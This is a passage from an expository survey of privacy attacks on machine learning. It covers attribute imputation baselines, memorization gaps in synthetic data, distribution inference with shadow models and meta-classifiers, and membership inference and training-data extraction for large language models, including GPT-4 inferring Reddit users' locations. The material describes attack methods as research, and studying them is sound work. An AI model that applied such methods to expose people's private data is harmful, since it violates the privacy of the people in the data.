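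Jayaraman and Evans tested an attacker whose 5,000 records all came from the smallest hospitals in Texas. Imputation from those records had a precision of 44%, compared with 62% from a representative sample. The white-box attack had a precision of 49% with either sample.

Kabir and colleagues ran their own comparison on Adult, a widely used set of US census records. The model predicts people's incomes, and the attacker tries to guess a hidden attribute with two possible values. They used two black-box attacks that need no sample. In one, the attacker enters both values and picks the one for which the model predicts the person's true income class. If both do, the attacker picks the value that makes the model more confident. The other attack uses only the model's predictions, not its confidence.

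They also let each attacker concentrate on the tenth of people who seemed easiest to attack. In some groups, the hidden attribute is strongly linked to income, so changing it greatly affects the model's confidence. An attacker can measure this effect in each group without knowing anyone's hidden value.

| Attack | Accuracy on everyone | Accuracy on the tenth that the attacker chose |
|---|---|---|
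| Ideal imputation | 74.5% | 77.9% |
| Practical imputation | 65.1% | 68.7% |
| Attack using the model's confidence | 70.0% | 86.7% |
| Attack using only the model's answers | 70.6% | 86.8% |

When tested on everyone, the attacks on the model did better than practical imputation but worse than ideal imputation. When each attacker chose a tenth of the people to guess about, the attacks on the model did better than both, though the attackers may have chosen different people. Kabir and colleagues conclude that practical imputation is the right baseline for judging whether the model helps an attacker, and that ideal imputation is a useful benchmark for how much the model leaks.

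This makes the baseline more realistic but also easier to manipulate. In one of Jayaraman and Evans's tests, 52% of the people in the training data had one of the two values, but only 10% or 20% of those in the attacker's sample did. Imputation then did worse than the attacks on the model, even with 5,000 records. But an attacker could often look up the true share in public statistics and correct the sample. A researcher can always make a model look more dangerous by basing the imputation on very poor data. Studies should therefore report results for several samples, as Jayaraman and Evans did.

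Neither baseline can show that a model stored somebody's record. To show that, we have to test the attack on people both in and outside the training data.

### The memorization gap

In *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) ran this test on published tables of records. To protect people's privacy, an organisation can edit the real records before publishing them, or it can train a generator on them and publish artificial records instead. The researchers compared 14 attacks on 13 ways of producing such tables.

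The attacker sees only the release and a few known details about each target. In most of the attacks, the attacker imputes the hidden value by training a model on the released records to predict it from the known details, then applying the model to the target. Golob and colleagues point out that every better method for filling in missing data is therefore also a better attack.

The study's score gives more weight to rare values. Suppose 750 of 1,000 people have low incomes and 250 have high ones. Guessing "low" for everyone would be right 75% of the time but would find none of the high earners. The study weights each correct guess by one over the frequency of the value, so each group counts for half of the total, and guessing "low" every time scores 50 out of 100.

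The memorization gap is the attack's score on training records minus its score on comparable records left out of training. Yeom's measure uses the same subtraction, apart from the weighting. Golob and colleagues present the gap as a practical test motivated by Narcissus resiliency, the definition that checks an attacker's output against fresh data.

In the main test, each release came from 1,000 records in the Adult dataset, and the attacker knew every attribute of each target except whether their income was high or low. The scores below are averages over three attacks.

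| How the release was made | Score on training records | Score on other records | Memorization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression (drops people with rare combinations of details and publishes the rest unchanged) | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| TabDDPM (a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic records) | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Rank swapping (exchanges some values between records) | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 |
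| Synthpop (a statistical program that generates one column after another) | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| MST at ε = 1,000 (a generator with differential privacy) | 59.9 | 58.9 | 1.0 |
| MST at ε = 1 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |

Only the gaps for cell suppression, TabDDPM and rank swapping were statistically significant. Large gaps are unsurprising when a release contains real records or parts of them. TabDDPM's gap is more worrying because every record it generates is artificial.

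TabDDPM and Synthpop show why one score is not enough. An attacker guessing the income of someone like Ben, whose record was not in the training data, scores 72.9 with TabDDPM's release and 72.1 with Synthpop's, so the two generators have captured the link between income and other details about equally well. For someone like Ana, whose record was in the training data, the attacker scores 86.4 with TabDDPM but only 73.7 with Synthpop. A researcher who tested the attacks only on outsiders would miss the additional risk that TabDDPM creates for the people who supplied the data.

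But the gap is not enough either, because it doesn't show how well the attacker guesses income. Synthpop and MST at ε = 1 both have gaps too small to distinguish from zero, yet the attacker scores 73.7 with Synthpop and only 54.9 with MST, which is little better than always guessing the same income.

Golob and colleagues therefore want both the score on training records and the gap. The score measures how much an attacker can find out about the people in the data. The gap measures how much of that comes from the use of their own records, which is the part a better generator could remove without losing the population patterns. If the score is high and the gap is large, the data holder should try another generator. If the score is high but the gap is small, the data holder has to decide whether to publish those patterns at all.

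Neither number shows how much the release added to what an attacker already knew. The study's baselines are simple, such as always guessing the most common value, which scores 50. But anyone can learn from public surveys that income rises with education. If imputation from such a survey would also score 72, Synthpop's release gave the attacker almost nothing new. A full account would need three scores: one without the release, one with it on new records, and one with it on training records.

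### What a small average gap can hide

All six generators with differential privacy had small gaps, even at ε = 1,000, so noise can't be the main reason. MST builds its records from a limited set of noisy counts, such as how many people have each combination of two details, so it has little capacity to store any one person's whole record. Golob and colleagues found a similar limit on overall attack success. Attack scores rose as ε increased to about 10 and then mostly levelled off, because the generators could not represent more detail however little noise they added.

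The amount of training data matters too. One attack's score against TabDDPM fell from 48.6 to 38.9 when the number of training records in Adult rose from 1,000 to 10,000. These scores are averages over many hidden attributes, so they are lower than those for income. In a set of health records, the score fell from 75.1 to 47.7 as the number grew from 1,000 to 100,000. The gap of 13.5 points might therefore be much smaller for a generator trained on a large dataset. But cell suppression became riskier with more health data, because fewer people had combinations rare enough for the method to remove.

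An average gap can also be close to zero even when a few people are badly exposed. Golob and colleagues scored each person in the training data separately, then compared the tenth of people whose known details were most unusual with everyone else. Attacks on TabDDPM's release scored 3.4 times as high for the unusual people as for the rest. Native Americans, who made up about 1% of the data, had an average score seven times that of White people. With Synthpop's release, unusual people were no more exposed than others.

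These scores cover only training records, so they don't separate memorization from population patterns. But Synthpop captures those patterns about as well as TabDDPM and shows no such difference, which makes memorization the more likely explanation. Cell suppression had the opposite effect on Native Americans because it removed many of their records. Their average score was 4.1, compared with 29.8 for White people.

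Membership inference tests can disagree about which people a generator has memorized. Golob and colleagues compared two such tests on TabDDPM's release. One looks for a published record very close to the target's. The other runs the attribute inference attack and treats a record as a likely member if the attack guesses its hidden values well. Both tests separated training records from others better than chance, but 3,269 of 10,000 training records were in the top half of one test's ranking and the bottom half of the other's. If the rankings had been unrelated, the number would have been about 5,000.

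The people flagged only by the first test mostly had ordinary known details but rare hidden values, and the release contained a near copy of their record. Those flagged only by the second test were more often women or members of racial minorities, with unusual known details and no exact copy in the release. An organisation that checks its release only for near copies would miss the second group.

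## Can facts about a whole training set be secret?

Distribution inference attacks try to learn about the data as a whole rather than about any one person in it. A rival of an online shop may want to know which of the shop's products sell best, and might find out from the shop's recommender system. Suri and Evans mention an attacker who uses a company's spam filter to estimate how many of its emails are negative in tone, and guesses from this that the company is having a bad quarter. Such facts lie between facts about one record and facts about the population, because no single record contains them but they may be specific to one organisation's data.

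### Whose secret is it?

In both examples the secret belongs to a company. Ateniese, Felici and colleagues described the first attack of this kind in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013) and warned that a vendor could use it to get trade secrets from a competitor's product. According to *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025), such an attack may embarrass the company but can hardly disclose anything private about the people in its data. The exception is a dataset that covers only one or a few people. In federated learning, for example, one participant may be a phone that holds only its owner's health measurements, so any fact about that dataset describes the owner.

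In *Distribution inference risks*, Hartmann and colleagues describe a similar danger in larger datasets. Suppose each person in a database of cancer patients contributes weight and blood pressure readings from several days. An attacker who has met a man can roughly estimate his readings. If the attacker can tell from a model whether its training data included readings like his, they may learn that he has cancer. Hartmann and colleagues call this distributional membership inference.

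A secret can also concern a group. Creţu, Guépin and de Montjoye (2021), in *Correlation Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, imagine a model that scores patients for depression and reveals that those from the inner city are more likely to have used illegal drugs. That could harm inner-city patients whose records were not in its training set.

Differential privacy for single records does not hide the secrets of companies or groups, because its guarantee weakens with every record that has to change. The owner of a training set could instead use the Pufferfish privacy framework and specify the share of women as the secret. But in a training set of 10,000 people, hiding whether 40% or 60% are women means hiding a change in 2,000 records instead of one.

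### How the attack developed

Ateniese and colleagues trained one model, which they called a meta-classifier, to recognise differences between other models. The attack usually has four steps.

1. The attacker collects data similar to the victim's and makes many training sets from it, some with the property of interest (say, mostly women) and some without it.
2. The attacker trains a "shadow model" on each set.
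3. The attacker trains the meta-classifier to tell from a shadow model's parameters, or from its answers to a fixed list of queries, whether its training set had the property.
4. The attacker applies the meta-classifier to the victim's model.

With this method, Ateniese and colleagues inferred the accent of the people whose voices had trained a speech recogniser.

Neural networks are harder to attack through their parameters because their neurons have no fixed order. If we swap two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, the network gives the same answers but its parameters are listed in a different order. In 2018 Karan Ganju and colleagues built a meta-classifier that ignores the order by processing each neuron separately and adding up the results for each layer. They tested it on networks that predict income from US census records. It was 97% accurate at telling whether the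 training data contained 38% or 65% women.

Suri and Evans reproduced this result, then repeated the test with no records shared between the attacker and the victim, and with the two kinds of training set matched in size and share of high earners. The accuracy fell to 62%, so the original attack had apparently relied mostly on differences between the datasets other than the share of women. An attacker could do slightly better without a model by looking at one person drawn from the hidden distribution. Guessing "65% women" if that person is a woman and "38% women" if he is a man is right 63.5% of the time.

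### A game with two distributions

Suri and Evans define distribution inference as a game. Everybody knows a distribution D and two ways of altering it, G₀ and G₁. For example, G₀(D) might contain 50% women and G₁(D) 60%. The trainer tosses a coin to choose b = 0 or b = 1, draws a training set from G_b(D), and trains a model on it. The attacker sees the model and guesses b. The attacker's advantage is

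| Pr[guess 1 | b = 1] − Pr[guess 1 | b = 0] |

An attack's accuracy depends heavily on the chosen pair, since 20% and 90% are much easier to tell apart than 20% and 30%. Suri and Evans therefore convert each result into the number of records that would reveal as much if the attacker could draw them directly from the hidden distribution. If the attacker estimates a share α directly, the conversion is simple. A random sample of n records gives an estimate with an average squared error of α(1 − α)/n, so an attack with a squared error of ω leaks the equivalent of

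n = α(1 − α)/ω

records. They applied this to models that judge from an X-ray of a child's hand whether the child is older than 11. The models never receive the child's sex, but a meta-classifier estimated the share of girls in their training data with an average squared error of about 0.001, which corresponds to being off by about 3 percentage points. If half the children are girls, n is 0.5 × 0.5/0.001 = 250. Averaged over all the shares that Suri and Evans tried, the result was 269 records.

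On their other datasets of people, the same measure gave between 5 and 11 records, which they took as a sign of real leakage. But an attacker who always answers "50%", without looking at a model, would score 24 records when the true share is 40%, and about 5 when it is 30%. The errors themselves are easier to interpret than this measure.

| Hidden share | Attack's average squared error | Error of always guessing 50% |
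|---|---|---|
| Girls, in hand X-rays | 0.001 | about 0.04 |
| Women, in photos of celebrities | 0.030 | about 0.1 |
| Young people, in photos of celebrities | 0.047 | about 0.1 |
| Women, in census records | 0.053 | about 0.1 |
| White people, in census records | 0.091 | about 0.1 |

The X-ray models therefore leaked a great deal about sex, and the census models almost nothing about race.

For an attacker who only chooses between two shares, Suri and Evans use a different formula:

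n = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log r

Here ω is the attacker's accuracy, and r is the smaller share divided by the larger one, either for people with the attribute or for people without it, whichever ratio is closer to 1. For an attacker who tells 50% from 52% with 95% accuracy, n is log 0.19/log 0.962, or about 42. This is only a lower limit, because the formula comes from a loose upper bound on what n records can reveal. The best possible guess from 42 records would be right about 55% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 6,800 records.

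The game also covers properties other than proportions. Suri and Evans trained models on a network of computer science papers linked by citations, then used a meta-classifier to estimate the average number of links per paper. The true averages ranged from 9 to 17, and the estimates were typically off by about 0.6. But they had varied the average by deleting papers with many or few links, so the attack may have detected other effects of the deletions.

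### Is it an attack or ordinary learning?

Suri and Evans admit that these attacks are "difficult to distinguish from the intrinsic purpose of statistical machine learning", and their game does not remove the difficulty. Suppose coughing predicts tuberculosis in G₀(D) but not in G₁(D). A doctor could win the game by querying the hospital's model about a few imaginary patients, and the hospital trained the model to make such predictions.

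A property of a training set might count as secret if the model doesn't need it for its task. Creţu and colleagues use this reasoning when they assume that the correlation between each input and the outcome is not secret, since the model exists to predict the outcome from the inputs. They tried to infer whether the correlation between two inputs was negative, low or positive.

An attacker who knows how each input correlates with the outcome can often guess how the inputs correlate with each other, even without a model. If two inputs each have a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome, for instance, the correlation between them must be at least 0.62. The table gives the average accuracy on artificial data with two inputs.

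| What the attacker uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3% |
| Correlations with the outcome, no model | 56.0% |
| The same correlations and a neural network | 82.3% |
| The same correlations and a logistic regression | 95.6% |

The models clearly revealed something they weren't trained to predict, but a model may still need this information to make good predictions. Suppose two inputs each have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, and all the variables are on the same scale. If the inputs are unrelated, the best linear model gives each a weight of 0.6. If their correlation with each other is 0.5, the information they provide partly overlaps, and the best weight is 0.4. Someone who knows each input's correlation with the outcome and sees the weights can calculate the correlation between the inputs. The developer can't hide that correlation without moving the weights away from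 their best values.

Companies may also want to hide facts that their models need. Hartmann and colleagues imagine a shop whose model uses the time of year to predict who will buy a surfboard. If sales peak in July, most of the customers probably live in the northern hemisphere. The model has to learn this seasonal pattern to be useful, but the shop may not want a competitor to know where its customers live.

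Another criterion is whether the model's owner intended to share the fact. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* defines the target of these attacks as a property that the model's producer did not intend to share. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) likewise treats such properties as confidential when they relate to proprietary information that the owner is unwilling to share. This criterion works well for trade secrets, but it can't determine whether anyone has lost privacy, because it ignores the people in the data. A lender could call it an attack when an auditor discovers that its training data included almost no Black applicants. A clinic might willingly publish a pattern that stigmatises its patients.

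### Three sources of leakage

Hartmann and colleagues found that whether a better model would have revealed less depends on which of three sources the leak comes from.

**The relationship being learned.** If the two candidate distributions differ in how the outcome depends on the inputs, as in the surfboard example, a perfect model leaks the most. Such a difference may also explain the X-ray result, which Suri and Evans could not account for. Girls' bones mature earlier than boys', so the same X-ray indicates a younger age for a girl than for a boy. A model that isn't given the child's sex has to predict an average of the two ages, which depends on the share of girls in the training data. Including each child's sex as an input would probably make the model more accurate and reduce this leak.

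A model can reveal facts about its training set when its assumptions are wrong. Suppose patients stay in hospital for one night plus one more for each earlier admission, but the developer uses a line that must predict zero nights for zero earlier admissions. If most training patients had one earlier admission, the line will have a slope of about 2. If most had ten, the slope will be about 1.1. The slope therefore reveals roughly how many earlier admissions the training patients had, even though the true rule is the same for all patients. A model with the right form would not leak this.

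Even a model of the right form will miss the true rule slightly when it is trained on too little data. The typical size of the error depends on how varied the training inputs were, so the error can leak information about that variety. This leak disappears as the training set grows.

The team tested each source separately by attacking neural networks trained on artificial data. When the relationship differed, networks that fitted the data better were easier to attack. To imitate wrong assumptions, the team kept the relationship the same and stopped training early, and the poorly fitted networks were easier to attack. When a shortage of data was the only problem, enlarging the training set from 512 to 2,048 records made the networks harder to attack. Developers can therefore reduce the leaks from wrong assumptions and scarce data by improving the model, but they can close the leak from a differing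 relationship only by making the model ignore some of what it could learn.

### Fairness training as a defence

In *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, Naidu (2026) tried to keep differences between groups from affecting a model's predictions. The attacker compares a model's accuracy on men and women, and guesses that the developer trained it on the group with the higher accuracy. To defend a model trained only on men, the developer trains it further on women, mixes in some of the men's records to preserve what it learned from them, and adds a penalty for violating equalized odds. This fairness rule requires the model to make positive predictions equally often for men and women with the same true outcome.

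| First training group and task | Accuracy gap between groups, before and after | Accuracy on the first group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Men, income | 14.3 to 2.5 points | 79.6% to 75.7% |
| White people, income | 15.3 to 3.7 points | 79.7% to 71.1% |
| Men, credit | 14.0 to 6.0 points | 70.3% to 69.7% |
| African-American defendants, reoffending | 2.0 to 3.4 points | 68.2% to 63.8% |

For the men's income model, training with differential privacy at ε = 1 reduced the gap only to 13.2 points. But most of the improvement from Naidu's method came from adding women to the training data, since the gap still fell to 4.2 points without the fairness penalty. When men made up between 50% and 90% of the original data, the gap was at most 1.6 points before any defence, so this attacker had almost nothing to exploit.

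A small gap also does not mean that the attack fails. Naidu proves that the difference in how often a model makes positive predictions for the two groups is at most

(violation of equalized odds) × W

where W runs from 0 to 1 and measures how differently the two distributions are composed. Naidu presents this as a limit on the attacker's advantage, but it compares one model's predictions for two groups, whereas the advantage compares the attacker's guesses about two models. Suppose the defence leaves every model 2 points more accurate on the group it started with. An attacker with enough test records could measure that difference and win the game every time. Naidu trained the models in one direction only, such as men first and then women, so the experiments don't show how often an attacker would guess correctly. They also leave out meta-classifiers.

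### What synthetic records reveal

An organisation that publishes synthetic records has a harder problem, because honest users expect those records to have the same composition as the real ones. An attacker can estimate the share of women in the original data by counting the women in the synthetic data.

Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025), in *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, studied an attacker who can request as many synthetic records as they like but has no real data and no access to the generator's parameters. The attacker groups similar records into clusters and picks the most central record in each. The team measured how far each central record was from the nearest real one, on a scale where 0 is an exact match. They tested six generators on four datasets.

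On the Adult census data, at least half of the 120 central records from GReaT, a language model that writes table rows, matched a real record exactly, and all were within 0.07 of one. For PATE-GAN, a generator with differential privacy, the median distance was 0.11. The team concluded that generators with differential privacy produce records further from real data, and reported that fewer than 10% of these generators' central records on Adult were within 0.1 of a real one. The paper's table of distances contradicts this. PrivBayes also uses differential privacy, but at least 90% of its central records were within 0.052, and its median distance was smaller than that of CTGAN, which doesn't use differential privacy.

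Mustaquim and colleagues describe these matches as evidence of membership leakage. But they trained every generator on all the available records, so they had no unused ones for comparison and could not calculate a memorization gap. The centre of a dense cluster is a typical record, which a fresh sample from the same population might well contain too. The attacker also can't measure the distances without the real data, so they don't know which central records match a real person. The experiment shows that synthetic records can reveal where the real data are concentrated, a pattern that a good generator is supposed to reproduce.

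The presence of a cluster can still be a secret. If a clinic's synthetic records include a group of HIV patients, a reader can infer that the clinic treats HIV. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) describes "property existence" attacks, which test only whether a subgroup appears in the data. Detecting a subgroup is often easier than estimating its size. In Suri and Evans's census tests, attackers could almost always detect when a training set had no women or no men.

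*QuanText* (2026) proposes a defence that the owner of a text dataset applies when releasing it, without retraining any model. As with noisy counts, though, any defence that hides a share from attackers also hides it from honest analysts.

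## How is the line drawn for large language models?

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Its training data have no clear boundaries between records. Ana's address might appear in a letter, in a reply that quotes the letter, and on a web page that copies both. To separate record-specific information from population patterns, researchers have to decide what counts as one record, and they usually can't afford to retrain the model without that record to see what changes.

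### Why word-for-word output is not proof

Researchers often test for memorization by giving a model the beginning of a training text and checking whether it continues the text word for word. A model that does so may not have learned the continuation from that text. For example, it may well complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because English speakers often use that name for an unknown man.

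In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested whether models can complete passages that were deleted from their training data. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then prompted them with the first 25 tokens of every training document. The model with 1.6 billion parameters reproduced the next 25 tokens exactly for 151,598 documents. For each model size, the team deleted all exact copies of the completed 50-token passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages.

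For a few of these passages, the team searched the original training data for similar text and found near-copies every time. They then tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of training text that shared five or more tokens in a row with one of the passages. About 1% of the passages survived this, and a larger share of these were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

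Many of those passages were still in the training data in a slightly different form, so the 40% figure doesn't mean that the models could have worked them all out from general knowledge. If the passage had been Ana's letter, a near-copy would expose her just as much as the original, and removing one copy would change almost nothing, as with the employee's 20 photos.

A developer could even hide a text in the training data. Liu and colleagues took passages too recent for the models to have seen and made up to 2,000 copies of each, replacing some of the tokens with random ones. After further training on copies in which about half the tokens were random, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could reproduce a tweet word for word. A search for long matching phrases would not have found the tweet in the data.

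Much of the text that models repeat is not personal. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) ran a similar experiment with another model and found that the model had memorized many software licences and other standard notices.

### Training with and without a text

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues proposed a stricter test in 2023, called counterfactual memorization. For a text x, it is

(average score on x of models trained with x) − (average score on x of models trained without x)

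The score measures how well a model predicts the text. If models predict "John Doe" equally well whether or not they were trained on the sentence about the murder, the models trained on it have not memorized it.

This is the comparison we made for Ana's tuberculosis, and for a text with many near-copies the difference will be close to zero.

The test also takes a lot of computation. To score 50 short texts in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) had to train a small model 50 extra times, once without each text, and repeat this for each random starting point. Training many models on random halves of the data, as Knolle and colleagues did with patients, scores all the records at once. But even one extra run may not be feasible for a model that takes months to train.

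### Changing the beginning instead of the training data

Tiwari and colleagues therefore proposed a cheaper test that needs only the finished model and a sample of its training data. Split a training text into a beginning, p, and an ending, s. The text counts as memorized if

Pr[s | p] > m and Pr[s | p] / Pr[s] > n

Pr[s | p] is the probability that the model continues p with s. Pr[s] is the average probability of s after beginnings drawn at random from the training data. The team used 5,000 beginnings for each text. The first condition selects texts that an attacker might realistically extract, and the second removes those whose endings are likely regardless of the beginning. The team set m at 1% for endings of four tokens and 0.01% for endings of 50 tokens. To choose n, they averaged the ratio over endings known to be easy to predict.

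They call this prior-aware memorization. In the experiment with 50 texts, its scores had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization scores, so the two measures rank texts in a similar order but often differ on individual texts. The invented figures below, with n set to 10,000, show why.

| Beginning and ending | Probability of the ending, model trained with the text | Same, model trained without it | Average after random beginnings | Ratio |
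|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The murder was committed by": "John Doe" | 5% | 5% | 0.001% | 5,000 |
| "Ana's phone number is": the number | 40% | 0.00001% | 0.00001% | 4 million |
| "Two to the power of 100 is": the 31-digit answer | 90% | 90% | 0.00001% | 9 million |
| "Ana's HIV test came back": "positive" | 90% | 50% | 0.02% | 4,500 |

The two tests agree that the model has memorized the phone number but not John Doe. The prior-aware test wrongly counts the 31-digit number as memorized, although the model could have calculated it. It also misses the HIV result. "Positive" is a common word, so its ratio is below the threshold, even though training on Ana's text raised the word's probability from 50% to 90%. This is a serious fault in a privacy test because many secrets consist of a common value and a person's name.

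Tiwari and colleagues applied their test to Llama and OPT, two families of language models from Meta, using models with up to 13 billion parameters. With the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the texts that met the first condition failed the second. Short names of people, places and organisations failed most often. The team also tested 1,000 passages from a public contest in extracting training data, each of which occurs only once in OPT's training data. About 40% of those the model could reproduce failed the second condition, so even a text that appears only once can be predictable.

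As the models grew, they reproduced more training text, but the share of that text that counted as memorized generally fell. Larger models are better at predicting common text, so counting word-for-word matches overstates their memorization more than it does for smaller models.

However, the published scores are hard to reconcile with the definition. For example, the name of Leon Jaworski, a Watergate prosecutor, has a ratio of only 3 after the words "special prosecutor". If this text met the first condition, the model would have to produce his name after a random piece of text at least once in 300 tries. That is implausible, so the scores may be on a different scale, such as an average per token. The 55% to 90% range is therefore better evidence that the older counts are too high than of the size of the error.

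### How many bits a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorization by compression. A model that gives a text probability q can help a computer store it in about −log₂ q bits, so a text that the model predicts well takes up little space. They compare the model with a reference model that stands in for the data distribution:

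unintended memorization = (bits needed with the reference model) − (bits needed with both models)

The computer uses whichever of the two models predicts the text better. If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the model under test, the model under test has memorized 50 bits of it. If the model under test needs 210 bits, the computer uses the reference model and the memorization is zero. Anything the reference model can also predict counts as generalization. This measure is close to the one in bits that Gavin Brown and colleagues used in their proofs, but it gives a figure for each text. Researchers can also calculate it, which they can't do with the test based on Kolmogorov complexity.

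The team first measured how much a model can store by training models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The models memorized more as the dataset grew, until they reached a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the average limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

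At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much, so it can't have memorized most of that text. But 3.6 gigabytes is enough for some 870 million ten-digit phone numbers, so the limit does not protect any particular person.

The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter from a similar experiment with random labels.

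The team then trained models on real text, from which they had carefully removed duplicates. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorized less of each passage and became better at predicting new ones. With enough data, the models completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so the team attributed all the remaining successful extractions to generalization.

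That result holds for small models, clean data and the average passage. Real training data contain many duplicates, and repeated passages are easier to memorize. The measure may also miss some memorization, because the team trained the reference model on a larger dataset that included the smaller model's training text. If both models had memorized Ana's letter, the measure would count it as text anyone could have predicted.

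### Tests that a blind classifier can pass

A test of membership inference needs some texts from the training data and some comparable texts that were left out. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company has both samples, so researchers have assembled them afterwards, often by date. The WikiMIA test, for example, uses Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. An attack might do well on this test by recognising old articles, even if it learned nothing from the model about which articles were in the training data.

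*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) checked eight such tests with "blind" classifiers, which have no access to the model. One classifier looked for dates in the text, and another learned which words were more common among members. The table shows five of the tests. Most of the figures are the share of members that the method identified while wrongly flagging 1% or 5% of non-members.

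| Test | Measure | Best published attack on a model | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (old and new Wikipedia articles) | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg (books) | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Scientific papers from two successive months | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
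| BookMIA (extracts from books) | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |

AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 50%.

Even a one-month difference in date could show in a paper's wording. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain either "GPT-4" or a label used in submissions to a conference that month.

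The blind classifier serves the same purpose here as imputation does for hidden attributes. Given these results, we can't tell from the tests whether the published attacks detected anything other than dates or topics, though the results don't prove that the attacks relied on either. Das and colleagues recommend testing only on models whose developers divided the data at random before training.

### The strongest attacks in fair tests

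*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports a fair test of LiRA, one of the strongest known attacks. The attacker trains many reference models on random halves of a dataset, so each text is in the training data of some models but not others. The attacker then checks whether the target model predicts the text more like the models trained on it or more like the rest. In effect, LiRA estimates counterfactual memorization and uses it to infer whether the text was in the target model's training data.

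The team trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million texts each, and used 128 reference models per attack. When they trained the target model with the usual single pass over the data, the attack's AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70, with no steady trend as the models grew. Ten passes over the same data raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.80 for one model. A very well-equipped attacker can therefore sometimes detect a text that the model saw only once, but usually not with confidence.

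Of the 1,000 texts the attack rated most likely to be members, 713 were. Half of the texts in the test were members, so guessing would have found about 500. In practice, an attacker may have far more non-members to sort through. If 1% of the candidate texts were members and the attack was otherwise equally good, only about 2.4% of the flagged texts would be members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise found that when members are rare, LiRA's precision drops substantially for models that generalize well.

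Hayes and colleagues also tried to extract the 713 training texts they had identified. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. For the easiest text, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. So an attacker can sometimes tell that a text was in the training data even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it in any one attempt.

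In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, but used less computationally demanding attacks that need no reference models trained from scratch. They used the OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public. They matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality, and excluded any non-member that overlapped heavily with the training data. A blind classifier then had an AUC of 0.50, as it should in a fair test. The best of the 18 attacks had an average AUC of only 0.68. One of the two attacks with that score, which is among the oldest and simplest, compares how well the model predicts a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it.

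The average conceals a large difference between kinds of text. The table gives the average AUC of the more effective attacks.

| Kind of training text | AUC |
|---|---|
| School maths problems with worked solutions (from a set called GSM8K) | 0.90 |
| The original GSM8K problems | 0.88 |
| People's conversations with a chatbot, used as examples in later training | 0.62 |
| General web pages | 0.62 |
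| Ordinary web pages about mathematics | 0.57 |
| Academic papers | 0.50 |

Repetition does not explain the difference, since each web page appeared nine times in the training data, while the worked solutions appeared hardly more than once. Membership in a small, purpose-made dataset can therefore be easy to detect even when the average text is safe. A collection of patients' letters might be more like such a dataset than like the web, but Shi and colleagues did not test one.

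When the team stopped matching members to non-members, the AUC changed by up to 0.42, rising for some attacks and falling for others. An unfair test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

Even a fair test has to classify each text as either in the training data or not, and that division doesn't always suit language. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text that was never in the training data may overlap with one that was, and that a paraphrase can keep the sensitive information without matching the original.

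### Working out where a stranger lives

An attacker can also use a language model to learn about someone whose writing was never in its training data. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an anonymous comment by someone who always gets stuck at a nasty intersection, waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 correctly inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers often have to make this unusual manoeuvre.

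The team collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles. They read the comments themselves and recorded each writer's age, sex, location, income and four other attributes wherever they could work them out. They then had nine language models guess the same attributes from the comments. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct.

| Attribute | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
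| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Income | 62.5% |

The results for location are the most impressive, because GPT-4 had to name a place, whereas anyone could guess a writer's sex correctly at least half the time without reading the text. But these figures cover only the attributes that the researchers had been able to infer with reasonable confidence, about a quarter of all those they looked for. The 86% figure for location therefore doesn't apply to Reddit users in general.

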